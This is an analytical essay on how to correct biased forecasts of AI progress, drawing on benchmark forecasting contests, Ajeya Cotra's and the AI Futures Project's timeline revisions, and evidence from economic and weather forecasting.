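For forecasts of dates, people can correct the speed of progress instead of the score. If an event was forecast for date *d*, the forecast was made on date *s*, and progress is moving at a fraction *p* of the expected pace, the corrected date is

*s* + (*d* − *s*)/*p*

The clearest example for AI is in a footnote to the AI Futures Project's grading of *AI 2027*. It describes the method in four steps: write a detailed trajectory, wait a while, measure how fast events are moving compared with it, and speed up or slow down the rest of the forecast to match. The scenario, published in April 2025, has AI go from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Events have moved at 0.65 times the scenario's pace, so the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 become 32, which moves the start of this process to late 2027. The same calculation moves the end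 to mid-2029.

The project then used its own model to adjust for the slowdown it expected in the growth of training compute and human labor, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Using a multiplier alone means assuming that the past pace will continue, so forecasters who expect a change have to adjust for it separately.

The result also depends on the averaging method. Using the median of the individual predictions (0.84) instead of the average by category would move the forecast for superintelligence a year earlier, to mid-2028.

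A multiplier can produce extreme results when the past miss was large. The Hypermind forecasters' median forecast path reached 50% on MATH after about 45 months, but Google published a score that high after about ten, so progress was 4.5 times as fast as forecast. If someone expects an event in five years, applying that multiplier shortens the forecast to about 13 months.

### Regressions and percentiles

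Adding a constant assumes that low and high forecasts are wrong by the same amount. A regression relaxes this by fitting

outcome = *α* + *β* × forecast

to past cases and putting the new forecast into the equation. A fixed shift is the special case in which *β* is 1. A *β* below 1 raises low forecasts and lowers high ones, or at least raises them by less. The 2025 results have some of this pattern, since the highest forecast, for SWE-bench Verified, was the only one of the four that was clearly too high.

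Fitting a line to past errors requires estimating a second number, the slope. A line through the MATH and MMLU results fits both exactly, as it would any two points, so there is no data left to judge the fit. Its slope is 0.34 in log-odds. Applied to the 2025 survey, the line predicts scores between 63% and 79% for all four benchmarks, regardless of what the respondents thought about each one, and the average error is the same as with no correction. Theil's method, which forecasting researchers use to remove systematic errors from human judgments, has a related weakness. According to *Adjusting judgemental extrapolations using Theil's method and discounted weighted regression* (1997), it can make forecasts less accurate when conditions change, because it corrects for biases that no longer apply.

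The last variant uses the percentile at which each past outcome fell in its forecast distribution, so it needs no common unit. If *F*(*x*) is the forecaster's probability of a result of *x* or lower, and *G*(*u*) is the share of past outcomes that fell at or below percentile *u*, the corrected probability is *G*(*F*(*x*)). If half of the past outcomes fell above the 74th percentile, as they did for the 32 Metaculus benchmark questions, the forecaster's 74th percentile becomes the new median. The method corrects the whole distribution, including ranges that are too narrow. However, it needs enough past cases to estimate *G*, and it can't fix a forecast that gave no probability to the range containing the outcome.

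Metaculus has tried something close to this. In the comments on Prieto's analysis, an employee asked how likely the site was to underestimate benchmark progress again. Prieto was about 80% confident that it had done so in the past, but expected that forecasters had already learned from this to some extent. Metaculus then opened a question on how much its community forecast would keep underestimating progress on AI benchmarks, with answers above 0.5 meaning continued underestimation. The employee reminded people to update their forecasts on the benchmark questions if the crowd's answer was far from 0.5.

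Asking a crowd to forecast the bias improves on using the average past error in one respect, because people can take into account that the bias may have changed. But some of those people have the bias themselves. And if many people adjust their benchmark forecasts for the predicted bias, it should disappear, which would make the prediction wrong.

### Shifting and widening

Past errors can be a reason to shift a forecast, widen its range, or both. The average error determines how far to shift it, and the spread of the errors around that average determines the width. Shifting the forecast and then setting the width from the full size of the past errors counts the bias twice. In the illustration, the two errors have a typical size (root mean square) of 1.41 in log-odds, but each is only 0.74 from their average.

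*Safety stock calculation with heteroscedastic, autocorrelated and heavy-tailed forecast errors* (2026) describes the same mistake in inventory planning. A company that forecasts sales too high orders too much stock. It may then add reserve stock on top of that because it treats the same bias as random uncertainty. The paper's method fits the whole distribution of past errors without assuming that they average zero, so one estimate covers both the bias and the spread.

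The range should also allow for uncertainty in the correction itself. For normally distributed, independent errors, the standard 80% range around the corrected forecast is

± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the past errors and *t* depends on how many there are. With two errors, *t* is 3.08. The corrected forecast of 96% for SWE-bench Verified would then have a range from 33% to 99.9%, which is useless for planning but is about as much as two errors can justify. With 20 independent errors of the same spread, *t* would be 1.33 and the range would run from 86% to 99%.

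The survey respondents' own ranges for 2025 were much more informative. Their 80% ranges contained about 77% of the outcomes on average, so there was little reason to widen them. Shifting them all by 1.20 would have meant that many no longer covered outcomes they had contained.

### Tests on forecasts not used in the estimate

According to *Debiasing forecasts* (2003), several studies have shown that removing systematic bias can make human forecasts more accurate. But the largest relevant test, from economics, is mostly discouraging. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation* (Eva and Winkler, 2023) used surveys of professional forecasters, some of which go back to 1968. For each quarter, Eva and Winkler calculated the average past error from data available at the time, used it to correct the forecast for three quarters ahead, and compared the squared errors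 of the corrected and original forecasts.

The correction made forecasts worse for 11 of 12 macroeconomic variables, including GDP and unemployment. It increased the squared error for one measure of inflation by 42%. Only forecasts of industrial production improved, by less than 1%. The corrections were based on at least ten years of quarterly errors, far more data than anyone has for AI, so a lack of data is probably not the main problem. Eva and Winkler think it more likely that the biases change over time. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, which summarizes a working paper by Roman Frydman and a co-author, also reports that the pattern of errors in professional forecasts of US inflation changed between 1970 and 2021.

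By contrast, subtracting the average error improved the forecasts of all eight interest rates that Eva and Winkler tested, reducing the squared error by 6% for the federal funds rate and by about 30% for the ten-year Treasury yield. Rates had fallen for decades, and forecasters kept lowering their forecasts by too little. This correction also beat regressing outcomes on forecasts for all eight rates.

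Records on AI benchmarks also move in only one direction, so the correction used for interest rates should work for them if forecasters keep underestimating the long trend. But the errors in the 2025 survey went both ways. The economists were also correcting forecasts of the same rates for decades, whereas scores on an AI benchmark often approach the maximum within a few years, and forecasters then have to apply the correction to a new test.

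Subtracting the average past error can make forecasts worse when the bias reverses, as it did in the Bank of Korea's inflation forecasts. The Bank tended to forecast inflation too close to its target, so its forecasts were too high when inflation was below the target and too low when inflation was above it. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* found that correcting by the average of recent errors increased the typical error by 22% to 30%, depending on the horizon, from 2020 to early 2024. Regressing outcomes on forecasts consistently failed to help. A correction that predicted each error from the previous one did better. It reduced the typical error by 26% at one horizon before 2020, and afterward it still improved the shortest-range forecasts but not the longer ones.

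The Metaculus tournament allows a similar test on AI, with many of the same benchmarks and the same platform throughout. Eleven of its benchmark questions resolved in June 2021, and the outcomes were on average at the 77th percentile of the forecasts. This suggests moving the median of the remaining forecasts up to about their 75th percentile. Doing so would have improved six of the 10 forecasts for January 2022, but only four of the 11 for February 2023. In total, the correction would have improved 10 forecasts and worsened 11.

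This is probably because the forecasts were made different lengths of time before the outcome. The first group closed four to nine months before, and on several tests forecasters had put most of their probability on scores very close to the existing record, which was then broken. The forecasts for 2023 closed 22 months ahead, so forecasters allowed for more progress, and on several of the tests they allowed for too much. They can't have been correcting for the earlier misses, because all these forecasts had closed before June 2021.

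## What forecasters did after learning of their misses

Forecasters who learn of a bias may remove part of it themselves. If the old bias was *b* and they have removed a share *k* of it, their new forecasts are still too low by (1 − *k*)*b*, and adding the full *b* makes them too high by *kb*. Ruth, the hypothetical forecaster who was always about 10 points too low, might raise her forecasts by 6 points after seeing her record. They would then be about 4 points too low, and adding 10 points to correct them would make them about 6 points too high.

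A full correction therefore makes forecasts worse if forecasters have already removed more than half of the old bias (*k* > 0.5), and this threshold is lower when the size of that bias is uncertain. If the two first-year errors on MATH and MMLU are treated as independent, the threshold is 0.31, so adding their average makes forecasts worse if forecasters have already removed a third of the bias.

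Someone who doesn't know *k* can use its expected value. For example, if forecasters are equally likely to have removed all of the bias or none of it, adding half of the bias gives an expected squared error of *b*²/4, while adding all of it or none of it gives *b*²/2.

One can estimate *k* by dividing the forecasters' error after they learned of their miss by their error before, then subtracting the result from 1. But errors also depend on how fast AI progresses. If progress slows, forecasters will seem to have learned from their miss even if they haven't.

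### The year after Minerva

Steinhardt registered his own forecasts on July 17, 2022, about two weeks after Minerva's results showed how far off the 2021 forecasts were. Metaculus forecasters gave similar but slightly more optimistic distributions that day. A year later, the MATH outcome fell at Steinhardt's 41st percentile and the MMLU outcome at his 66th. He judged that the Metaculus forecasters had done a little better, because he was too low on MMLU by more than he was too high on MATH.

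Hypermind accepted new forecasts until August 14, so its participants had almost an extra month and could read Steinhardt's reasoning. On MATH, the test with the famous earlier miss, they removed most of their bias, and their range was narrower than his but still contained the outcome. On MMLU, the outcome was far above their range for the second year in a row. Their median in July was 72.5%, which Steinhardt publicly called too low at the time. The outcome was 86.4%, a miss of 0.88 in log-odds, nearly twice the previous year's 0.47.

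The MATH forecasts were also good partly because progress slowed. In 2021, the Hypermind forecasters had expected the score to rise by 0.67 in log-odds over the first year, and it rose by 2.61. Steinhardt's final median of 73% implied a further rise of 0.98, and the actual rise was 0.82. The rise he expected was only about one and a half times what the Hypermind forecasters had predicted for the first year, although the actual rise that year was almost four times their prediction. If the score had risen by 2.61 again, it would have reached 93%, and his forecast would have been 20 points too low.

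Superforecasters seem to have learned less from the same news. Those in the 2022 tournament could revise their forecasts until October. A well-calibrated 95th percentile should have a 5% chance of being too low, but by August 2023, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that the 2024 MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance that the MMLU score would. They gave 15% and 30% chances that the scores would exceed the 95th percentiles of the tournament's AI experts.

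### Before and after o3

The AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025 offers a cleaner comparison, because an important result came out while it was running. The survey was open from November 30, 2024, to January 20, 2025, and OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). The leaderboard described by the AI Futures Project includes 138 people who answered before the announcement and 275 who answered after it.

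Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that after o3 raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to about 24%, the median forecast went from around 30% below the eventual outcome to around 10% above it. These must be percentage points, since Binksmith and colleagues note that o3's score already exceeded the earlier median. The outcome was 40.7%, so the two medians were about 11% and 51%.

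The survey's overall median of 40% looked very accurate, but it combined two groups that had erred in opposite directions. The survey would have seemed to show underestimation of progress if more people had answered before the announcement, and it would have shown overestimation if everyone had answered after it.

In log-odds, the error went from +1.75 to −0.40, which gives a *k* of about 1.2, so the later respondents had moved about a fifth too far. Part of the overshoot came from a difference in testing rather than from overexcitement. The 24% came from OpenAI's own testing, while the highest score that Epoch AI measured for o3 was 18.7%. Respondents who added a reasonable amount of growth to OpenAI's figure would have ended up about five points too high on Epoch AI's scale, which is half of the overshoot. But Epoch AI's analyst, who knew about the difference in testing, also said he had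 updated too much on o3. In May 2025 he had still expected the record to clearly pass 50% by the end of the year.

Starting figures also skewed the other forecasts. On SWE-bench Verified, Binksmith and colleagues did not count o3's reported 72% because OpenAI had allowed five attempts at each problem. The best score that counted in December 2024 was 62%, so anyone who started from 72% was 10 points too high, and the median forecast was 7 points too high. On Cybench, the survey listed a record of 35%, although the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1, and the median forecast was 20 points too low. Forecasters who simply trusted the starting figure they were given can apparently look as if they overcorrected for past misses on one test and undercorrected on another.

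The comparison is weakened because different people answered before and after. Those who wait until January to fill in a survey about AI may be more or less optimistic than those who respond in the first week, but this seems unlikely to explain a gap of 40 points.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Ajeya Cotra's published forecasts span several rounds of feedback. She answered the 2025 survey on December 13, 2024, a week before o3 was announced. She reports in Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and far too low on revenue, which she expected to be about $17 billion and which reached $30.5 billion. She felt that she had made the opposite errors in earlier years, expecting too little progress on benchmarks and too much real-world usefulness, but she had not written down clear predictions then. If she was trying to correct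 for those errors, she overcorrected, though she doesn't mention any such adjustment.

In January 2026 she made a new set of forecasts for the end of that year.

| Quantity | Value known in January 2026 | Median for end of 2026 | 20th to 80th percentile | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon on software tasks | 4.8 hours | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours | about 12 hours in February |
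| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | 169 | not given | 174 in November |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | $60 to $300 billion | over $200 billion expected |

Cotra's revenue forecast looks too low again, even though she had just analyzed her earlier underestimate of the same quantity. She described $110 billion as roughly a fivefold increase, matching her estimate of growth in 2025, but it is 3.6 times the starting figure. A fivefold increase would have given about $150 billion. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July, Wiblin (2026) expected OpenAI and Anthropic alone to pass $200 billion by the end of the year. That figure is an extrapolation, and the year isn't over.

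Cotra's time horizon forecast became outdated soonest. From 2019 to 2025, the 50% time horizon had doubled a little less than twice a year, and continuing that trend would have given somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The horizon seemed to have been doubling faster recently, so Cotra raised her median to 24 hours. If she had fully accepted the faster trend, which Wiblin puts at a doubling every four months since the middle of 2024, she would have forecast about 47 hours. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment covered only about 30% of the distance between the values the two trends predicted.

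She wasn't unusual in this. In an informal poll, about a dozen staff at METR, which runs the test, gave an average probability of 68% that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and 29% that it would pass 32 hours.

METR then estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Because the 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, Cotra gave more weight to the model's results on the 19 software tasks in METR's test that would take a person more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In her March update in Planned Obsolescence (2026), she guessed that the true horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

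Cotra also gave a reason to expect the trend to steepen. A one-hour task such as fixing a bug is hard to divide among people, because each step depends on the last. A month-long project divides more easily, and a project of several years is mostly a collection of shorter ones. If so, AI agents that can reliably do two weeks of work might be able to manage much larger projects by splitting them up. She doubted that this would work fully, since planning the split takes skill and an overview of the whole project. But to the extent it works, a correction based on past errors in hours will be too small, because going from 100 hours to 1,000 may be easier than from 1 to 10.

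### The index forecast and the August review

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026, put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, five points above Cotra's median forecast with seven weeks of the year left. The previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was 169, the same as her median. She had expected the index to rise by 15 points in 50 weeks, and it rose by 20 in 43, about 1.6 times as fast.

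Some of that may come from a slightly outdated starting value. Epoch AI later gave a score of 155 to GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI had released a month before Cotra's forecast. Had she started from 155, she would presumably have predicted 170, and progress would have been about 1.5 times as fast as she expected.

Most of the gap opened after June, when the record was 162.5, only about two points above a straight line to Cotra's forecast. Over the next five months the record rose by 11.5 points, about twice the rate of 14 points a year that Epoch AI had measured since September 2024. Mathematics scores rose sooner than the index as a whole. Cotra had calculated that an index of 169 would correspond to about 85% on the three original tiers of FrontierMath, but guessed that the actual score would be nearer 80%. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on a revised version of those tiers around the time of its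 release in June, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* (2026).

Cotra had also predicted what AI systems would be able to do in five areas. In each she named one task that she thought they had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026 and a harder one that she gave about 20%. She reviewed all ten in August, in Planned Obsolescence (2026):

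- In mathematics, several AI systems had earned perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, including on the hardest problem. AI had also found new results worthy of a top journal, although readers doubted that it could write the papers by itself.
- In video games, Claude models had finished two Pokémon games. They were still far from top players at the card game Slay the Spire 2.
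- AI could probably make a simple visual novel from a one-paragraph prompt, but not a very good text adventure.
- A coherent four-minute film seemed close, and a ten-minute film of festival quality seemed possible by December.
- Nobody had documented an AI system organizing a child's birthday party from start to finish, and a wedding was clearly out of reach.

She concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. That estimate depends on how early the successes came and how close the remaining tasks seemed, because the number of completed tasks doesn't establish it alone. She had expected AI systems to manage four of the five easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of the year. They had so far managed about three and arguably one, so the final tally could still match her forecasts exactly.

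Her January forecasts had included a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2026, and smaller chances of more extreme events. In August she declined to raise these mechanically. One reason was that she had chosen the ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI. AI's early success at them is therefore weaker evidence about research, where much of the work is deciding what to do. Later evidence supports this caution. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

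The other reason is that several people whose views she respects had told her in January that her forecasts were probably too optimistic, and she hadn't lowered the 10% in response. The good news since then is a reason to raise the number and her peers' doubts are a reason to lower it, so the original may be about right. She had said something similar in March, when 10% again seemed reasonable to her after others had called it high.

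A mechanical correction might not have changed much anyway. If full automation had a constant 10% chance of arriving in each year of progress at the expected pace, progress 40% faster would raise the yearly chance to 1 − 0.9^1.4, or about 14%. The increase would be larger if the chance grows as AI improves, which is more realistic, but calculating the increase requires knowing how quickly the chance grows.

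### Revisions by a standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel shows whether a larger group changed its mind. In mid-2025, and again in April and May 2026, the institute asked its panel how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 on the scale is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Electricity is at level 8 and agriculture is at level 9.

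The Forecasting Research Institute found that, among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them. Although both averages rose, 11% of participants lowered their answer by more than one level, while 15% raised theirs by that much. Nobody will know the outcome until 2040, so it is too early to tell whether the revisions made the forecasts more accurate.

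On some questions, superforecasters had come to expect faster AI progress than the experts did. The median superforecaster expected an AI model to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success in 2028, while the median expert expected this in 2030. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had predicted slower progress than the experts on every AI result compared so far. A correction estimated from that tournament would therefore shift the superforecasters' forecasts toward faster progress by more than the experts', widening the gap between the two groups on the software question.

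The panel's short-range forecasts were still too low. For the end of 2026, the median forecast of the 80% time horizon was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. Mythos's 80% time horizon, published before the survey closed, was already 3.1 hours. Mythos may have been an unusually large jump, in which case slower growth would follow. But the record would still reach almost 7 hours by the end of the year if it doubled every seven months, and 12 hours if it doubled every four.

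The experts' answers also imply an oddly abrupt slowdown after 2026. Rising from the 1.5 hours listed in the survey to 3.4 by the end of 2026 means doubling about every seven months, while then taking until 2030 to reach 8 hours means doubling about every two and a half to three years. Medians of separate questions need not fit together exactly, but a difference this large suggests that the experts applied the recent trend to their forecast for the current year and then expected it to nearly stop.

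The starkest case is in mathematics. In the panel's second wave, in 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems each with a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts said 30% or less, and another quarter said 81% or more. In November 2026, little more than a year later, mathematicians had an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best known of the seven.

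As a yes-or-no forecast, 60% was on the right side, but the event came surprisingly early. If the chance had been the same every year, 60% by 2040 would have meant only about 7% by November 2026, and even 81% would have meant about 12%. Most experts presumably expected the chance to grow with time, which would make those early probabilities smaller still. This is a single event, in the subject where AI has moved fastest, but the timing surprised these experts even though they made their forecasts four years after the Hypermind contest and three years after Minerva, when progress in mathematics had already surprised forecasters.

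### Timelines that moved both ways

The AI Futures Project, which expects faster progress than most of the panel, has revised its dates in both directions. When it published *AI 2027* in April 2025, Eli Lifland's median date for a superhuman AI coder was 2030. By early 2026, his median was early 2032 for a slightly easier milestone, the "automated coder", which is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. In February, the project was still giving 2029 as Daniel Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation and the early 2030s as Lifland's.

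Two months later, both had moved their dates earlier by about a year and a half, Kokotajlo to mid-2028 and Lifland to mid-2030. Lifland had previously moved his date later, so this change returned it to roughly where it began.

The AI Futures Project gave different kinds of reasons for its revisions. New models and a revised version of METR's test suggested that time horizons were doubling faster than the project had assumed. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. These changes look like ordinary learning from data. Kokotajlo also decided that an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of one year of work instead of three, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a doubling every four months, that change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months, roughly a third of his revision. It may be right, but it is a judgment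 about one recent model, and overreaction is most likely in such judgments.

The project gave a little weight to the views of AI company researchers, some of whom still expected automated research sooner than the project did. It also noted that Anthropic's coding product had reached $2.5 billion in annualized revenue nine months after release.

The project's 2025 model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, but Lifland chose 2030 to allow for unnoticed mistakes in the model. In hindsight, 2030 seemed the better forecast. In August, Lifland therefore moved the new model's date later as well, but by less than before, because the project had tested the new model more thoroughly. Lifland still had to guess how large the adjustment should be.

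Kokotajlo and Lifland work from the same model and the same news, but their median forecasts have stayed about two years apart, which Lifland called somewhat concerning. New evidence has moved both forecasts by similar amounts without showing which forecaster is biased.

### Learning, overreaction or a change of pace

The three clearest comparisons give very different values of *k*. Errors are in log-odds, with positive values meaning that forecasts were too low.

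| Test | Error before the news | Error after the news | Implied *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Hypermind in 2021 and Metaculus in 2022 | +1.94 | −0.22 | 1.1 |
| MMLU, Hypermind in both years | +0.47 | +0.88 | −0.9 |
| FrontierMath, before and after o3 | +1.75 | −0.40 | 1.2 |

If these forecasters had simply learned from their misses, all three values should fall between 0 and 1, but none does. Two are slightly above 1, close enough that chance could explain the difference, and they suggest that a dramatic result removes most of the bias on the test where it happened. Adding the old error to either of those later forecasts would have been a serious mistake. The MMLU result suggests that even the same forecasters don't reliably apply the lesson to the next test.

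We can check for overreaction without knowing the true pace of progress. If forecasters use news well, the direction of their last revision shouldn't predict the direction of the next. People who react too little will keep revising in the same direction, while people who react too much will have to reverse. Lifland's dates reversed direction. Wiblin describes a similar reversal in the wider field, where timelines began to shorten again while he was finishing an explanation of why they had grown longer. In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" and thought it would take a decade to make them work. Two months later, he compared them to a powerful alien tool.

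Over the same months, Epoch AI's index kept to the trend it had followed since late 2024. GPT-5, which many people saw as a failure, was on that trend. Such large swings in mood are hard to explain as learning when progress was steady. But the swings appeared mostly in informal remarks, and people may be more careful when they have to write down a number. Wiblin's own estimate moved by only about a year in the first half of 2026.

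A change in the pace of progress can cause forecasting errors even in people with no bias. If an index rises by 6 points a year for two years and then by 14 points a year for three, someone who always expects last year's growth to continue will make three correct forecasts and one that is 8 points too low. On average, the forecasts are 2 points too low, but adding 2 points to each would make the three correct ones wrong and leave the fourth 6 points too low. Both growth rates come from Epoch AI, which measured 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024 and 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Wiblin cautions that other ways of analyzing the data show a smaller acceleration.

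Cotra's two misses for 2026 help to separate these explanations, because she made both forecasts on the same day. For the index, she continued the recent trend of about 15 points a year, which held until progress sped up in the summer. She could not have predicted that speedup by studying her past errors. For time horizons, the faster trend was already more than a year old, and she gave it less than full weight, as the panel's experts did three months later. That error looks more like the old bias. It is also easier to fix, because a forecaster can compare the growth a new forecast implies with the past year's growth and ask what would explain the difference.

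Forecasters seem most likely to overreact just after a single striking result, especially one that the developer measured itself. They seem to keep underestimating progress longest when the evidence arrives gradually or comes from a little-discussed test. Revenue doesn't fit this pattern well, because the miss was large, public and thoroughly discussed, yet Cotra's next forecast still assumed slower growth than the year before.

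The next AI Digest survey will test this on a larger group. It closed on January 25, 2026, less than two weeks after Cotra's forecasts, and the AI Futures Project's post inviting people to take it also reported how the 2025 forecasts had turned out. Respondents who learned from those results should have smaller errors on revenue and public concern than the 2025 group, while those who overreacted should have errors in the opposite direction. The 2025 benchmark forecasts were about right, so if the new ones turn out too low, the most likely explanation is that AI progress sped up after respondents answered.

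## Corrections that are re-estimated over time

A fixed correction goes wrong when the bias changes, as it does when forecasters learn of their misses. A running correction tries to follow the bias by averaging past errors with more weight on recent ones. The rule for updating it after each round of forecasts is

*c*(new) = *c*(old) + *a* × (latest error left after correction)

where *c* is the amount to add to each forecast and *a* is a weight between 0 and 1. With *a* at 0 the correction never changes, and with *a* at 1 it equals the latest uncorrected error. In between, the latest error gets a weight of *a*, the one before it *a*(1 − *a*), the one before that *a*(1 − *a*)², and so on. For *a* = 0.5, the weights are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on.

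### Following a bias that moves

Suppose Ruth, the hypothetical forecaster who was always about 10 points too low, starts with a correction of +10. She then learns from her record, so her bias shrinks for three rounds, but progress speeds up and the bias returns. With *a* = 0.5, the rule gives these results in percentage points:

| Round | Error without correction | Correction | Error left | Next correction |
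|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6 | +10 | −4 | +8 |
| 2 | +2 | +8 | −6 | +5 |
| 3 | +1 | +5 | −4 | +3 |
| 4 | +5 | +3 | +2 | +4 |
| 5 | +10 | +4 | +6 | +7 |

The running correction is too large while the bias shrinks and too small when the bias returns. Its average miss is 4.4 points, only modestly better than 4.8 with no correction and 5.2 with a fixed correction of 10. With *a* = 0.1, it adapts so slowly that the average miss is 4.9 points, slightly worse than with no correction.

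A large *a* has the opposite problem. Tom's errors were +12, −11, +9, −14 and +4, so he has no bias to correct. With *a* = 0.5 and a starting correction of zero, the rule responds to his first error by raising his second forecast, which was already too high, and its later corrections are also in the wrong direction. His average miss rises from 10 points to 13.4. With *a* = 0.1, it rises only to 10.5.

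If the bias is constant and the errors scatter around it independently with variance *s*², the correction itself ends up with a variance of

*s*² × *a*/(2 − *a*)

That is the variance of a plain average of (2 − *a*)/*a* errors, which is 3 errors for *a* = 0.5, 19 for *a* = 0.1 and 39 for *a* = 0.05. A smaller *a* makes the correction more precise but slower to respond when the bias changes. If the bias changes suddenly, the correction still misses a share (1 − *a*)ⁿ of the change *n* rounds later. It takes one round to absorb half of the change with *a* = 0.5, about seven with *a* = 0.1 and about 14 with *a* = 0.05.

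### Weather

Weather services have the longest experience with re-estimating corrections over time. Their main method is model output statistics (MOS), which fits a statistical relationship between a computer model's forecasts and the weather that followed (*What is MOS?*, from NOAA, the US agency that runs the National Weather Service). The fit removes the average bias over the years used to estimate it, but forecasts can still run too warm or too cold for weeks at a time.

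*Bias Correction of MOS Temperature and Dewpoint Forecasts* (Glahn, 2012) added a running correction to MOS forecasts to deal with those shorter spells. The correction uses the rule above with the sign reversed. Glahn tested weights of 0.025, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1 on forecasts up to 11 days ahead at 1,319 US stations.

In the cool season, every weight greatly reduced the bias. In the central United States, the 11-day forecasts had been 3°F too cold on average, and a weight of 0.05 removed nearly all of that. But only the two smaller weights consistently reduced the average size of the errors. The larger ones reduced the bias more but made individual cool-season forecasts less accurate, so choosing a weight by its effect on bias alone would have led to the wrong one.

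Temperature forecasts for Appleton, Minnesota, show how a large weight fails. The forecasts were clearly too low for the first few days of October 2011. With a weight of 0.1, the correction rose to +2.5°F, but it peaked only after the run of low forecasts had ended.

Hamill (2021), in *Comparing and Combining Deterministic Surface Temperature Postprocessing Methods over the United States*, found that a running correction made three-day temperature forecasts without model output statistics (MOS) nearly as good as uncorrected one-day forecasts. The best weight on the latest error was smaller at longer range, because random errors are larger there and more of them must be averaged to estimate the bias.

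Hamill also compared the running correction, which was updated daily, with regressions fitted to 19 years of data. The running correction left the least bias in 2019, the test year, but the regressions had smaller overall errors for forecasts more than about a day and a half ahead.

Running corrections also perform poorly when weather patterns change. *Strengths and weaknesses of MOS, running-mean bias removal, and Kalman filter techniques* (Cheng and Steenburgh, 2007) compared MOS with two corrections that adapt within days. MOS was the most accurate overall, and it did better than the adaptive corrections when the bias changed dramatically, for example as large weather systems moved through. The adaptive corrections did better in calm winter spells, when cold air sat in valleys and the bias persisted.

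Re-estimating a correction is much easier for weather than it would be for AI, for two reasons. A station supplies a new error every day, so a correction that gives each new error a weight of 0.05 absorbs half of a change in bias within two weeks. And neither the atmosphere nor the computer model reacts to the correction. The model changes when its developers release a new version, though, and the old errors can then be misleading. To get errors for the version Hamill used, NOAA reran it for every day from 2000 to 2019, which produced two decades of them at once. Nobody can do the same with human forecasters, because they already know what happened.

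### Economics

Economists often add a model's recent error to its next forecasts, a method called intercept correction. They do it mostly to cope with structural breaks, which are lasting changes in the economy that make old relationships misleading. *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change* (Clements and Hendry, 1996) analyzes a drawback of this method, which is that the latest error includes that quarter's random shock as well as the effect of the break. If a break has raised the outcome by 5 points and the shock adds 2, the correction will be 7, and the next forecast will be 2 points too high on average.

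Adding the latest error to a forecast one quarter ahead doubles the variance of the forecast error, and at longer ranges the variance can more than double. Adding the average of the last four errors instead raises the one-quarter variance by only 25% if the shocks are independent, but it removes the bias fully only if the break that caused it happened at least four quarters ago.

Clements and Hendry then tried this on a model of British wages, prices and unemployment. They estimated the model on data up to the end of 1979 and used it to forecast through early 1993, a period in which the old relationships seem to have shifted. The table below shows the errors in the wage forecasts, in approximate percent. A negative average means the forecasts were too high. The last column is the root mean square error, calculated from their averages and standard deviations.

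| Range | Correction | Average error | Standard deviation | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | None | −0.9 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 1 quarter | Latest error | −0.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 quarter | Average of last four | −0.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 12 quarters | None | −8.9 | 3.7 | 9.6 |
| 12 quarters | Latest error | −3.2 | 12.2 | 12.6 |
| 12 quarters | Average of last four | −4.1 | 8.0 | 9.0 |

For forecasts one quarter ahead, both corrections clearly helped. At three years ahead, adding the latest error removed almost two-thirds of the bias but made the typical miss about 30% larger, because the model compounded each quarter's noise over the following quarters. Adding the average of four errors instead helped slightly. Both corrections made three-year price forecasts worse, raising the typical miss from about 7% to 11% with the average of four errors and to 15% with the latest error alone. Forecasts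 of AI thresholds are usually made years ahead, so the three-year results are probably more relevant.

*An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) compares such corrections to insurance, which costs something in normal times and pays out after a break. It adds that intercept corrections can make a break worse, and that many past forecasting failures happened even though forecasters were using them.

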